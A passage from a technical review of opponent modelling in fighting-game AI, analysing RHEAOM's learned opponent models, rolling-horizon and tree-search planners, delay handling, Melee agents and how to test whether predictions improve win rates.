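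Q-learning learns the values themselves, −0.1 for the kick and +0.3 for the special. It ranks the special slightly ahead, and softmax turns the two values into probabilities of 40% for the kick and 60% for the special. With 54 other actions at values near zero, the kick gets 1.6% and the special 2.4%, which is close to picking at random. How much this matters depends on whether the planner uses the top-ranked action or draws one from the probabilities.

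The 54 actions that the opponent never tried cause a further problem. Each action has its own weights in this network, and Q-learning updates only the value of the recorded action, so an untried action keeps its random starting value. With Tang and colleagues' starting weights, those values spread over roughly ±0.3, so several untried actions would probably start with higher values than the special. This may be part of what Tang and colleagues meant when they attributed Q-learning's slower and less steady progress to over- and underestimated values.

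### Moves the model did not choose

The policy gradient formula assumes that the policy being trained chose each recorded action, so actions with a higher probability under that policy appear more often in the records. In RHEAOM, the opponent chose the actions. *ExPoSe* (2022), a paper on search during play, points out that this makes the policy gradient biased. The standard correction multiplies each record by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that chose it.

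In the example, the opponent's probability was about 8/9 for a kick and 1/9 for the special. If the model gives each move a probability of 1/2, each kick gets a weight of 0.56 and the special gets 4.5. The weighted returns add up to −0.45 for the kicks and +1.35 for the special, compared with −0.8 and +0.3 without the correction. The correction cancels out how often the opponent played each move, so only the move's average return matters.

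Tang and colleagues' formula has no importance weights, so how often the opponent chose each move still affects the result. If the eight kicks in the example also earned +0.1 each, a corrected policy gradient would still end up choosing the special every time, because 0.3 is more than 0.1. The uncorrected version makes each move's probability proportional to its total return, which is 0.8 for the kicks and 0.3 for the special, giving 73% for the kick and 27% for the special. This result lies between the opponent's actual habits, at 89% and 11%, and the opponent's best response. The bias is useful for predicting this particular opponent.

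The *N*-step return has a similar bias. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the return's target includes the rewards of the recorded player's next few actions, as though the player would carry on in the same way instead of improving. This makes the values too pessimistic, and more so as *N* grows. *Gated Q-learning* (2026) notes that deep reinforcement learning programs still commonly use uncorrected *N*-step returns because they can then learn from fewer samples. The pessimism does less harm when modelling an opponent who will probably carry on in the same way than when searching for the best possible play.

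Negative returns cause more trouble. If the records contain only the eight kicks at −0.1, policy gradient lowers the probability of a kick and raises the probabilities of the other 55 actions, none of which the opponent has used in that state. *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* (2020) calls this problem propensity overfitting, where a policy that learns from someone else's records may avoid the recorded actions altogether if the rewards are badly scaled. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, applied policy gradient to human-written texts and set a floor under the rewards so that none of those texts would receive a negative return.

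RHEAOM has no such floor, and its reward makes negative returns common. The reward is the size of the opponent's lead after each step, so it depends mostly on who is already winning. Take two exchanges:

- The opponent is 80 points behind, lands the special for 120 and goes 40 ahead. The reward is +0.1.
- The opponent is 80 points ahead, loses 40 to a counter and is still 40 ahead. The reward is +0.1.

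The opponent's best and worst moves receive the same reward. If the reward were the change in the lead, the best move would receive +0.3 and the worst −0.1. Matera and Basile define their reward this way, as the damage dealt in the last step minus the damage taken, plus a small bonus for closing in on the opponent.

When the program leads from start to finish, every reward and return in the round is negative, so policy gradient makes all of the opponent's recorded moves less likely. When the opponent leads throughout, all the returns are positive and the model learns to imitate the opponent, with the most weight on moves that preceded a large lead. The same habits could therefore produce two very different models, depending on who won the previous round.

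The usual remedy is to subtract the average return from each return before training. In the original example the average is −0.056, so each kick counts as −0.044 and the special as +0.356. These sum to zero over the nine records, so the untried actions no longer gain from the kicks' losses. Tang and colleagues' formula omits this step. RHEAOM-PG still won more than half of its rounds against each of the other versions with all three characters, so the flaw can't have severely weakened it.

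### The likely move and the dangerous move

A model whose predictions drift from the kick towards the special reflects what the opponent ought to do more than what it usually does. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that the supervised model predicted the opponent's actions more accurately, but mainly predicted common actions and missed the rare, damaging ones. In their view, reinforcement learning balances modelling the opponent accurately with creating an opponent that plays well.

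Planning against a strong opponent moves the program back towards minimax, the chess method that assumes the best reply. In the example, suppose the program can either counter or jump. The counter gains 40 points against the kick but loses 120 to the special, while the jump avoids both and gains nothing. Against the opponent's real habits, the counter gains an average of 8/9 × 40 − 1/9 × 120, or about 22 points per exchange. A program that plans only for the special jumps every time, so it does clearly worse here than one with an accurate model.

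The counter loses points on average once the opponent uses the special more than a quarter of the time. At one time in three, the average loss is about 13 points per exchange. But the kick is still the most likely move, and RHEAOM's planner simulates only one opponent action at each step. If the planner takes the top-ranked action, the supervised model will always predict a kick and the planner will keep countering. Policy gradient ranks the special first, which in this case leads to the right choice. A planner that weighted every likely move by its probability could also make that choice with the more accurate supervised model, so some of policy gradient's advantage may come from how the planner uses the prediction.

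In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the less accurate opponent model won more, but evidence from a strategy game seems at first to contradict this. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) varied the opponent and the opponent model separately, with no learning during the game. RHEA, the planner that RHEAOM uses, did better with an accurate model, but the benefit shrank quickly as the model became less accurate. When the opponent's policy was uncertain, assuming that the opponent never acts could be the best choice.

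Both results can hold because accuracy counts a missed kick and a missed special equally, although with ZEN's moves one does 12 times as much damage to the program as the other. A model can be wrong more often and still correctly predict the moves that do the most damage. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction between fitting another player's behaviour and adapting in ways that affect decisions, and compares methods by how much they lose after the other player switches behaviour.

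Pang and He found a similar gap in text generation. They gave more weight to human-written words that already had high probability under their model and that a second model scored as typical of human writing. When the model wrote questions about a passage, its score for overlap with human-written questions rose from 14.2 to 16.1. But its perplexity on human-written text, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 29 to 158. This loss was acceptable because Pang and He wanted good text. The lost accuracy matters more when predicting an opponent's next move, unless the errors all fall on harmless moves.

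The returns also depend on how the program itself played, which makes them a less reliable guide to dangerous moves. The special earned +0.3 because the program failed to avoid it in the one exchange where it came up. If the program had jumped, the return would have been close to zero and the model would have learned much less from it through policy gradient. The model therefore learns what worked against the program in the last round, and with a move this rare, it may learn that from a single lucky hit.

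### Changing the program instead of modelling the opponent

RHEAOM trains its network to predict the opponent's moves and uses a planner to choose its own moves. Two studies from 2025 model the opponent implicitly, by adjusting the program's own choices during play.

Matera and Basile's online agent is the most similar to RHEAOM-Q. It also uses Q-learning with a single layer of 126 × 56 = 7,056 weights, but it learns values for its own actions rather than the opponent's, and it updates them at every step rather than between rounds. Since it starts with no useful values, a Monte Carlo tree search program acts as its teacher. At each step the teacher estimates a value for every action, and the agent adjusts its weights to reduce both the usual Q-learning error and the gap between its values and the teacher's. It keeps the teacher's estimates for only the last three states.

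The weight on the second error shrinks by 1% at each step until it reaches a floor of 0.001. If the weight starts at 1 and the agent takes one step per frame, the teacher's influence becomes negligible within 12 seconds. After that, the agent relies mostly on what it learns from the fight.

The online agent played too few rounds to show much about its strength. It won six of 11 rounds against the standard tree-search fighter, five of 11 against an agent that Matera and Basile had trained beforehand for about eight hours, and two of 11 against their third fighter, which combines tree search with a genetic algorithm. Twenty people then played three rounds against each of the three agents. They felt most competent against the online agent, with an average of 2.53 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.51 against the third. They also reported fewer negative feelings. Both differences were statistically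 significant.

Matera and Basile consider the online agent the most promising for player engagement. But players may have rated it well because they enjoyed winning, which would explain the ratings just as well. They found the online agent the least challenging, though that difference was not significant, and most of them did not know the genre. Matera and Basile acknowledge that they had no rule-based opponent for comparison. They also had no version of the agent with its learning switched off, so the study can't show whether it adapted to anyone within three rounds.

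The other study, *Adaptive AI for competitive gaming*, which PeerJ Computer Science accepted in October 2025, used the commercial game Street Fighter II. Its network takes 28 numbers describing the game state and 10 describing a possible action, and predicts the reward for that action. The program plays the action with the highest predicted reward 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. The network is far larger than RHEAOM's, with a memory layer, an attention layer and three other layers. Together they have roughly 83,000 weights by the standard formulas.

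The program trains this network with particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. It searches with forty particles, each a candidate set of weights. Each particle's next step combines its current direction with a pull towards the best set it has found and another towards the best set any particle has found. The best set is the one whose predicted rewards have the smallest squared error on stored experience, which holds up to 100,000 past transitions. The program starts a new search when the opponent's behaviour changes by about 30%, measured by its movement and how often it attacks, blocks and uses combos. A search takes 2.3 seconds on average and runs in the background, while the program chooses each move in under 100 ms. Taking 100 ms per move would still be too slow for FightingICE, which needs an input every frame.

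Sixty people, 20 from each of three skill levels, played ten games against each program. The adaptive program finished with an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1,550. The best of the four rival programs reached 1,532, a gap that corresponds to the adaptive program winning about 53% of games between them. A version without the swarm updates reached only 1,420. That 130-point gap corresponds to the adaptive program winning 68% of games, which would be strong evidence that it learns during play if the comparison were sound.

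It is unclear what the static version had learned beforehand. The paper describes the adaptation as free of pretraining but also reports 36 hours of computation to simulate 10,000 matches. If the static version had little training of its own, the 130 points would measure the value of having any training at all. The timing of the updates is also unclear. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer asked whether the program changes itself in every frame or in a separate thread. The published version describes the updates as happening during matches in one passage and between matches in another.

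The statistics contain errors too. The main test compares the adaptive program with its strongest rival over 60 players. Its reported rank sum of 15, *p*-value of 0.031 and effect size of 0.42 can't all be right. The ranks of 60 players add up to 1,830, so a rank sum of 15 would mean that almost every player's results favoured the same program. The effect size would then be 0.98, and the *p*-value would be far below one in a million.

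The study's adaptation score is also a poor measure of adaptation. It is 1 minus the average change in a player's behaviour from one block of ten matches to the next, so a program that never changes would get the top score. The human players scored exactly 1.00, which would mean that their behaviour didn't change at all, while the static version scored only 0.68. Reviewers asked for the formula, and the paper gained an appendix with it before publication, but the problem remained.

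*Personalized Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Fuchs, Gieseke and Dockhorn, 2024) combines the two approaches in FightingICE. One model learns to imitate the human player during the game, while a second program trains in the background to beat the imitation and periodically takes over as the player's opponent. Because the first model only predicts the player's moves and the second program finds strong replies, the design avoids the conflict between likely and dangerous moves in RHEAOM-PG's single network. The imitation model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that detects when the player's behaviour has changed and relearns it.

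Fuchs and colleagues report that the imitation was right 82–87% of the time on its training data, but they don't report accuracy on new data. The inputs included the action the player was already performing. If the records came from every frame, many of the predictions would have been easy, since a player in the middle of a kick is still kicking one frame later. Five players played three games each against this program and against the standard tree-search fighter, and rated them 7.0 and 6.6 out of 10. With so few players and ratings that varied by about a point, the 0.4 difference could easily be chance.

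## Feeding the prediction into the planner

A trained model helps only if the planner can use its prediction to choose a better move. In the attack-guard-throw game, the planner does this by calculating the average score for each of its three moves. If the model predicts that the opponent will attack 60% of the time, guard 30% and throw 10%, attacking averages −0.5 points, guarding +2 and throwing −3, so the planner guards. Without a model, the planner still has to assume something about the opponent, and if it assumes that all three moves are equally likely, it attacks.

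| Opponent's attack / guard / throw | Attack earns | Guard earns | Throw earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10% | −0.5 | +2 | −3 |
| One third each | +1.7 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 10 / 30 / 60% | +4.5 | −5.5 | +2 |

If the model predicts 60/30/10 but the opponent plays 10/30/60, guarding loses 5.5 points an exchange, while the planner that assumed random play gains 4.5. If the opponent always plays in one of these two ways, the prediction has to be right more than 80% of the time for following it to earn more than assuming random play.

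Three sums are not enough in a real fight, because moves take time and each one changes what both fighters can do next. The planner therefore simulates sequences of moves in the forward model, which requires an opponent move at every step.

### Evolving a plan

Rolling horizon evolution (RHEA) keeps a few candidate plans and improves them by selection and random changes. In the version that Tang and colleagues built for RHEAOM, each decision goes like this:

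1. The program creates seven plans, each a sequence of four random actions.
2. It runs every plan through the forward model from the current state. At each of the four steps, the opponent model takes the simulated state and returns one opponent action. The forward model then applies both fighters' actions and produces the next state.
3. It scores each plan by the state at the end.
4. It keeps the best plan, called the elite, and replaces the other six. Each new plan takes each of its four actions at random from either the elite or one of the other old plans. In 85% of cases, the program then swaps one of the four for a random action.
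5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, and plays the first action of the highest-scoring plan.

Each pass needs 28 queries to the model, one for every action in every plan. With 40 available actions, there are about 2.5 million possible four-action plans, so RHEAOM tries only a tiny fraction of them. Tang and colleagues set the mutation rate high to make it explore more. They also tried the common technique of starting each search from the unused part of the previous plan, but it made little difference with plans this short.

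Half of a plan's score is the program's lead in hit points at the end, divided by the starting 400. If the plan ends the round, this half is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The other half rewards actions that are rare among the seven plans in the population, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. To calculate it, the program counts how many times each of the plan's four actions occurs in the population, adds the counts, divides by 28 and subtracts the result from 1.

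If the count runs position by position, as the division by 28 suggests, each extra plan that shares an action lowers the score as much as losing 14 hit points would. ZEN's standing kick does 10 damage, so an unusual plan can outscore one that lands a kick. The program also uses this score to pick its final move, so variety can affect what the fighter does as well as what the search explores.

### Errors along the plan

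The later steps of a plan depend on the earlier predictions. Suppose the model predicts a kick but the opponent fires a projectile. In the simulation, the opponent is now recovering from a kick at close range, so the model's next prediction is for a situation that never happened. If the model were right 60% of the time at every step, all four predictions in a four-step plan would be right only 13% of the time.

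RHEAOM scores a plan only by the hit points after its fourth action, so a wrong prediction of the opponent's fourth move can change the score as much as a wrong prediction of the first. But RHEAOM plays only the first action before planning again with newer data, so a wrong prediction of a later move does harm only if it changes which first action RHEAOM chooses.

This should affect shorter plans less. The 2020 paper *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* tested that in Ground War, a strategy game where two armies fight over a map of 8 to 10 connected positions. The opponent was a script that attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders ten to one. RHEA planned against models of this script with attack thresholds from one to one up to ten to one. With four-action plans, a model helped only if its threshold was nine or ten to one. At lower thresholds, RHEA did better by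 assuming that the opponent never moved.

When plans were a single action long, performance still fell steeply as the model became less accurate, but models with thresholds from four to eight no longer did significantly worse than no model. Plan length therefore explains part of RHEA's sensitivity to a wrong model, while the rest remains unexplained.

### Building a tree

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) divides its time differently. Paliyawan, Kusano and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Motion Gaming AI for Health Promotion*, built an exercise game on top of FightingICE's sample MCTS fighter. They describe four steps, which the program repeats until time runs out:

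1. **Selection.** Starting from the current situation, the program moves down the tree and picks one of its own actions at each level.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the end of a branch that is not yet too deep and that it has visited often enough, it adds a node for each possible next action.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the actions on the path in the forward model, against the same number of random opponent actions.
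4. **Backpropagation.** It takes the change in its own hit points minus the change in the opponent's, and adds the result to the average of every node on the path.

In the selection step, the program picks the action with the highest value of

*X* + *C*√(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *X* is the action's average result so far, *n* is how often the program has tried it, *N* is how often it has visited the situation, and *C* sets how much to explore. In the small game, suppose the planner has tried guarding 40 times for an average of +2, attacking 8 times for an average of 0, and throwing twice, also for an average of 0. With *C* = 3, guarding gets 3.3, attacking 3.0 and throwing 5.9. The planner tries the throw next, because two results say little about it.

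The opponent model belongs in the simulation step, where its predictions replace the random actions. Kim and Kim made a similar change, replacing five random actions with the opponent's five most frequent ones. Tang and colleagues added their trained networks to Thunder, the MCTS fighter that won the 2018 competition, without needing a new kind of model.

In the sample fighter, the nodes represent only the program's own actions. Each visit to a node can involve different opponent moves, and the node's average combines the results. With enough visits, this average approaches the value that the three sums give exactly in the small game.

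MCTS also searches the near future more heavily. Every iteration chooses a first action, but with a budget of 50 iterations, only the last few, if any, choose a third. RHEA spends the same effort on all four actions. The Ground War study gives this as a possible reason why MCTS tolerated wrong models much better than RHEA did. Against the script that attacked at ten to one, MCTS did better with any of the models than with none.

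### Searching for the opponent's moves

A planner can also choose the opponent's moves by search, without any record of how this opponent plays. In Ground War, one version of MCTS built a second tree for the opponent and added a node to each tree in every iteration. Both trees used the same selection rule, but the opponent's tree favoured the moves that had worked best for the opponent.

In the attack-guard-throw game, the two trees would adapt to each other much as the players do in fictitious play. If the program's tree selects mostly attacks, guarding scores well in the opponent's tree, and as that tree shifts towards guarding, throws score well in the program's tree. This pushes both sides towards a mixture of moves, though they are not guaranteed to reach the 40/40/20 equilibrium.

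The study compared these assumptions in two tournaments, one for each planner. Each included six scripts and seven versions of the planner, with 500 games for every pairing. These are the average win rates:

| Opponent's moves in the simulation | RHEA | MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| Random | 51.2% | 53.4% |
| A fixed script | 51.1–53.9% | 51.3–51.9% |
| A second search tree | not tested | 54.5% |

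The second tree's one-point lead over no model could easily be chance, even though each average covers 6,000 games. The scripts did worst for MCTS because most opponents in the tournament did not play like them. A script was clearly better against an opponent that did. With the right script, MCTS beat one opponent in 63.4% of games, compared with 54.0% for the second tree. Using a second tree to search for the opponent's moves is therefore a reasonable choice against an unknown opponent, but it gives up the gains from knowing how the opponent plays.

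According to the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), Baier and Kaisers argue that in multiplayer games, a player's own actions often affect the score much more than good predictions of opponents' moves do. Their method groups situations by the player's own past moves and ignores those of opponents.

RHEA can also search for the opponent's moves by evolving plans for both sides. *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* (Liu, Pérez-Liébana and Lucas, 2016) describes a program that keeps ten plans of ten actions for each player. It scores each plan by its average result against three plans drawn at random from the other side. It then keeps the best two plans on each side, breeds the other eight from them, and repeats the process until its 10 ms run out.

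In a game where two spaceships each try to get behind the other, the coevolving planner averaged 76.1 points out of 100 over 100 games against each of five rivals. RHEA, which evaluated its plans against random opponent plans, scored 70.1, and an MCTS planner that assumed a random opponent scored 68.3. But the coevolving planner scored exactly 50 against each of those two, as it would if every game ended in a draw. Most of its lead came from games against a much simpler rival that looked one step ahead, where it scored 87 and RHEA scored 58.

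In early trials for the Ground War study, coevolution performed poorly, so the result does not carry over to every game. A fixed plan also can't react to what the other side does. In the small game, the two populations could cycle from attack to guard to throw and back, so the program's move would depend on when time ran out. Liu and colleagues suggest computing an equilibrium from the two populations and mixing the plans accordingly.

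### One likely move or several

A model such as RHEAOM's produces a probability for every action, but a simulation step needs a single action. The simplest choice is the most likely one, which Yamamoto and colleagues used, simulating several actions only when they tied for most likely. Without a tie, this method always picks the same action for the same probabilities and needs only one simulation per plan.

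Planning against only the opponent's most likely action can make the planner choose the wrong move. With a prediction of 40% attacks, 35% guards and 25% throws, the planner would guard and lose 0.5 points on average, while attacking would gain 0.75.

The planner could instead draw each opponent action at random according to the predicted probabilities. With enough draws, each move's average score is accurate, but with only a few it depends heavily on chance. Guarding is the best move against the 60/30/10 prediction from the start of the section. Yet if the planner tries each of its three moves once, each against its own draw, guarding scores highest only about half the time, because a throw drawn against a guard scores +10, more than any other result.

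Even if the planner uses the same draw for all three moves, it always plays the best reply to a single random move. It therefore guards 60% of the time, throws 30% and attacks 10%, and earns an average of 0.25 points instead of 2. The planner needs about 25 draws per move before the gap between guarding and attacking is twice its standard error.

MCTS handles random draws of the opponent's action more easily, because it tries the same first action many times. RHEA runs each of its seven plans once per pass, so a lucky plan can become the elite. RHEAOM's pseudocode reruns all seven plans on every pass, which tests the elite again. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the opponent model returns its most likely action or a random draw. Tang and colleagues describe the model as estimating the action the opponent will most probably and effectively take, which suggests it returns the most likely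 one.

A compromise is to simulate the opponent's few most likely moves and weight each result by the probability of that move. With three opponent moves at every step, a four-action plan would need 81 runs, or 567 for all seven plans. If the planner considers three moves only at the first step and uses the most likely move after that, it needs 21 runs per pass instead of 7. The prediction is also most reliable at the first step.

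### The cost of a query

Every query takes time away from the search. At one microsecond per query, RHEAOM's 28 queries per pass would use 2.8 ms over 100 passes, about a sixth of the 16.67 ms frame. At 0.1 ms per query, a single pass would use 2.8 ms, and the planner could finish at most five passes in a frame even if the simulations took no time. Tang and colleagues kept their network small for this reason. A planner can also save time by passing the states of all seven plans to the network together at each step.

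An opponent model can add computing time beyond the time spent querying it. In the Ground War study, the scripted models took only about 800 nanoseconds to pick a move, but adding any model roughly doubled the time per decision, from 0.8 ms for RHEA and 1.6 ms for MCTS. Ground War's simulator recalculates the game only when a player acts, so an opponent who acts doubles its work. FightingICE simulates every frame, so an active opponent should add proportionally less.

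### Bringing an old view up to date

In FightingICE, the planner receives game data that is 15 frames old, so a plan that starts from this data is a quarter of a second out of date. Tang and colleagues therefore run the forward model from the delayed state before they search.

The program has a record of its own inputs during the missing frames, but it has to predict the opponent's. This is easy when the opponent was in the middle of an attack. If the data shows the third frame of a 30-frame kick, the opponent is now on the eighteenth, unless a hit or a cancel cut the kick short. If the data shows the opponent standing still, they may have started almost any move since. An opponent who begins a move every half second will begin one during the missing 15 frames about half the time, so in this case the planner needs the opponent model to estimate the current state as well as to predict future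 actions.

Asayama and colleagues tested the effect of delay by giving the scripted fighter T3C data up to 100 frames older than usual. Its scores fell against five of six opponents. When the only prediction was their straight-line estimate of the opponent's position, the fighter did best predicting 2 frames ahead, with another peak at around 16 to 20 frames.

Whether a player can react to an attack instead of predicting it depends on the attack. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on the simple fighting game Footsies, compares the player's reaction delay with each attack's startup and recovery. If an attack is too quick to block on reaction but has a long recovery, a player who avoids it can still punish it by reacting. The game's two special attacks have recoveries long enough for this at any reasonable delay.

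Reinforcement learning researchers study the same problem for agents that act alone. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes the standard approach, which combines the last state the agent saw with all the actions it has taken since. The agent can estimate the current state from these, and standard learning methods can then find the best possible policy under the delay. But with 54 actions and a delay of seven steps, each state can be combined with more than a trillion action sequences.

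### Melee at human speed

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent that learned to play Melee, a fighting game Nintendo released in 2001, by playing against old versions of itself. The researchers took it to two tournaments and reported results against ten ranked professionals. The agent knocked out each of them more often than they knocked it out, but part of its advantage was speed, because it acted every second frame with no added delay.

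Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, then delayed the agent's actions by holding each one in a queue for a fixed number of steps before it reached the game. They first trained standard agents for a day against the game's built-in opponent, with delays of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 250 ms. Learning speed and final scores both dropped sharply as the delay grew. The same happened in five of six Atari games, and results in the sixth, Ms. Pacman, were mixed.

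One solution is a network that takes the current state and the oldest action in the queue and predicts the next state, then repeats this for each later action in the queue. The agent chooses its next action based on the final predicted state. For position and speed, the network predicts a change and adds it to the old value. For each character's animation, which has more than 300 possible values, it predicts probabilities. Training compares every predicted state with what actually happened.

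Firoiu and colleagues tested three agents with a delay of four steps, or 200 ms. One made no predictions, one predicted two steps ahead and one predicted all four. Against the built-in opponent, the predicting agents did slightly worse, perhaps because that opponent is easy to exploit and the extra network slowed their training. But when the three played each other, the agent that predicted all four steps beat the other two by a wide margin.

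They then challenged Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world at the time:

| Delay (average) | Steps predicted | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (208 ms) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 steps (208 ms) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 steps (242 ms) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The predicting agents won five games out of 15, which is respectable at a reaction time close to a person's. This is weaker evidence that prediction helped, because even if all the agents had been equally good, there was about a 15% chance that the predicting ones would get all five wins. The matches between the agents are better evidence because they compare versions at the same delay.

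With a delay of nine steps, the agent had to run its network nine times per decision and couldn't keep up with the game. Firoiu and colleagues considered using the same network to plan beyond the present, but warned that the network's errors would build up and that a search would tend to pick plans that exploited them.

The network also takes only the agent's own actions as input, not the opponent's, so it learns the habits of its training partners as though they were part of the game's physics. It has no separate opponent model to update during a three-round match when an unfamiliar opponent plays differently. Firoiu and colleagues suggested training the network on both players' actions, so that an opponent model could supply the opponent's predicted actions.

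Later methods deal with the accumulating errors more directly. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) trained a transformer, a neural network that processes whole sequences, to predict all the missing states at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. It was tested in mazes with delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) handles delays that vary, as they do over a computer network. Its agent keeps a probability estimate of the current state and updates it whenever late data arrives.

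Melee agents have since moved towards learning from human play. The successor to Firoiu's agent first learns by imitating recorded matches, which makes it play much more like a person, according to vladfi1's code page for the project, *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*. The agent in *project nabla* (2022) learned from nearly 100,000 recorded matches but did not learn while playing. It had a delay of only 2 frames, while its developer estimated about 18 for a human.

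*Faynt* (2026) trained agents with 10 million and 75 million parameters on about 840,000 ranked matches, then with reinforcement learning. The Slippi-AI agents they played against had delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 ms), while Faynt had none, so those matches were not a fair comparison of skill. But the smaller Faynt agent also won all 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI with no delay.

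## Testing whether the prediction improves play

A program that predicts its opponent may still win because it has a good planner or weak opponents. To measure what the prediction adds, researchers have to compare the same planner under different assumptions about the opponent. Neither Yamamoto and colleagues (2014) nor Kim and Kim (2017) did this for their programs. Tang and colleagues did it for RHEAOM, and their results are the best evidence that a model learned during play helps. A strategy-game study from the same year, which shares an author with theirs, found that the same kind of planner often did best without an opponent model.

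### Four versions of one planner

A fair test compares at least four versions of the program. The first has no opponent model, so its simulated opponent usually stands still. The second chooses the simulated opponent's moves at random. The third uses the learned model, and the fourth uses the opponent's true policy, which is possible when the opponent is a program the researchers can run.

The attack-guard-throw game, with standing idle as a fourth move, shows how much these assumptions matter. Against an idle opponent, attacking and throwing each earn 10 points and guarding earns nothing, so a planner with no model never guards. Against an opponent who picks all four moves equally often, attacking earns the most, an average of 3.75 points. The table gives the average score of these choices against an opponent who guards too much (30% attacks, 50% guards, 20% throws) and one who attacks too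 much (60% attacks, 30% guards, 10% throws).

| The planner assumes | It plays | Against the over-guarder | Against the over-attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idle opponent | Attack or throw | −0.5 or +2 | −0.5 or −3 |
| A random opponent | Attack | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The true policy | The best response | +2 | +2 |

If the planner with no model happens to break its tie in favour of throwing, it scores as much against the over-guarder as a planner given the opponent's true policy, but it loses 3 points an exchange against the over-attacker. A poor assumption can look excellent against one opponent, so the test needs several.

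Comparing the learned model with the random one shows how much of the gain comes from predicting this opponent rather than simulating any opponent who moves. Using the opponent's true policy shows how much a better predictor could improve play. If the agent plays barely better with the true policy than with no model, a better predictor can't help much. If it plays far better with the true policy than with the learned model, the predictor is limiting its performance.

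The versions also need the same time per move, so that time spent querying a model counts against the version that uses it. Tang and colleagues' programs all had to answer within one frame, so their results account for this time. The strategy-game study instead gave every version 50 search iterations, so its results leave out the extra time that querying takes.

### How many rounds are enough

If a program wins a share *p* of *n* rounds, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 200 rounds and a share near 50%, this is about 3.5 percentage points. A program as strong as its opponent would therefore win less than 43% or more than 57% of the rounds about one time in twenty.

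Comparing two versions is harder because luck affects both results. With 200 rounds each, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so only a gap of about 10 points is convincing. Tang and colleagues ran each test five times, for a total of 1,000 rounds, which reduces the standard error of a difference to 2.2 points. To reliably detect a 2-point gap, each version would need about 5,000 rounds. At normal speed, with rounds of up to 60 seconds and five-second breaks, that would take up to 90 hours per version.

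This arithmetic assumes rounds are independent, but a learning program carries its model from one round to the next, so something misleading it learns early on can affect many later rounds. Tang and colleagues report 95% intervals from ±1 to ±7 points, whereas 1,000 independent rounds would give ±3 at most. The intervals wider than ±3 suggest that some runs differed by more than luck in individual rounds would explain, although five runs are too few to be sure.

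### RHEAOM against the 2018 entries

Tang and colleagues tested five versions of their program against five entries from the 2018 competition. Three of those used tree search: Thunder, KotlinTestAgent and JayBotGM, which took the first three places. MogakuMono, in fourth, used reinforcement learning, and UtalFighter, in eighth, followed a simple script. Both fighters always used the same character. These are the average win rates over the five rivals:

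| Opponent model | GARNET | LUD | ZEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 69.6% | 73.4% |
| Random | 85.2% | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Supervised learning (SL) | 87.6% | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Q-learning (Q) | 86.4% | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Policy gradient (PG) | 89.6% | 93.1% | 87.3% |

With every character, RHEA won more often with each of the learned opponent models than without one. The models raised its win rate by 22 to 24 percentage points with LUD and 9 to 14 with ZEN, far more than chance would produce. With GARNET the gain was only 2 to 5 points, and RHEA's win rate without a model was already 84.5%.

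Results with the random model suggest that prediction doesn't account for all of the improvement. With LUD, simulating random opponent moves raised the win rate by 10 points, nearly half the gain from the learned models. Simulating an opponent that acts, even arbitrarily, apparently let the planner evaluate the fight better than simulating one that stands still. With ZEN, the random model lowered the win rate by 23 points. It won only 11.3% of rounds against KotlinTestAgent and 50.5% against Thunder, while the policy-gradient version won 72.1% and 76.4%. Tang and colleagues think the random moves distorted the planner's evaluations and led to bad decisions.

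The paper uses UtalFighter, a scripted opponent, as an example of what an opponent model adds. RHEA without a model was only slightly better than this script, while every version with a model won more than 85% of rounds against it. But one of those versions chose the opponent's predicted actions at random, so RHEA did not need accurate predictions to beat UtalFighter, even though a script is the easiest kind of opponent to predict.

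The table includes no version of RHEAOM that plans with the opponent's true policy, so it can't show how close the learned models came to the result with a perfect opponent model. Such a version would have been hard to build for the three rivals that use tree search, because they spend much of each frame choosing one move and RHEAOM's planner needs 28 opponent moves for every pass through its plans. Researchers could slow the game clock to make time for this, but the test would then no longer include the time limit.

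The win rates also combine rounds in which the models had very different amounts of training. Tang and colleagues started each model from random weights and tested it over 200 rounds. The average lead in hit points against UtalFighter levels off over time, so the models probably kept learning well beyond the three rounds of a match. Tang and colleagues write that the model gives no advantage in the first round and usually brings a significant improvement afterwards, but they don't report results for each round separately. Yamamoto and colleagues did, and saw most of their program's improvement between the first and second rounds.

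### The versions against each other

Tang and colleagues also had the five versions fight one another. These are the win rates against the version with no model:

| Opponent model | GARNET | LUD | ZEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 59.7% | 56.3% |
| SL | 50.9% | 82.2% | 67.8% |
| Q | 34.2% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| PG | 51.5% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

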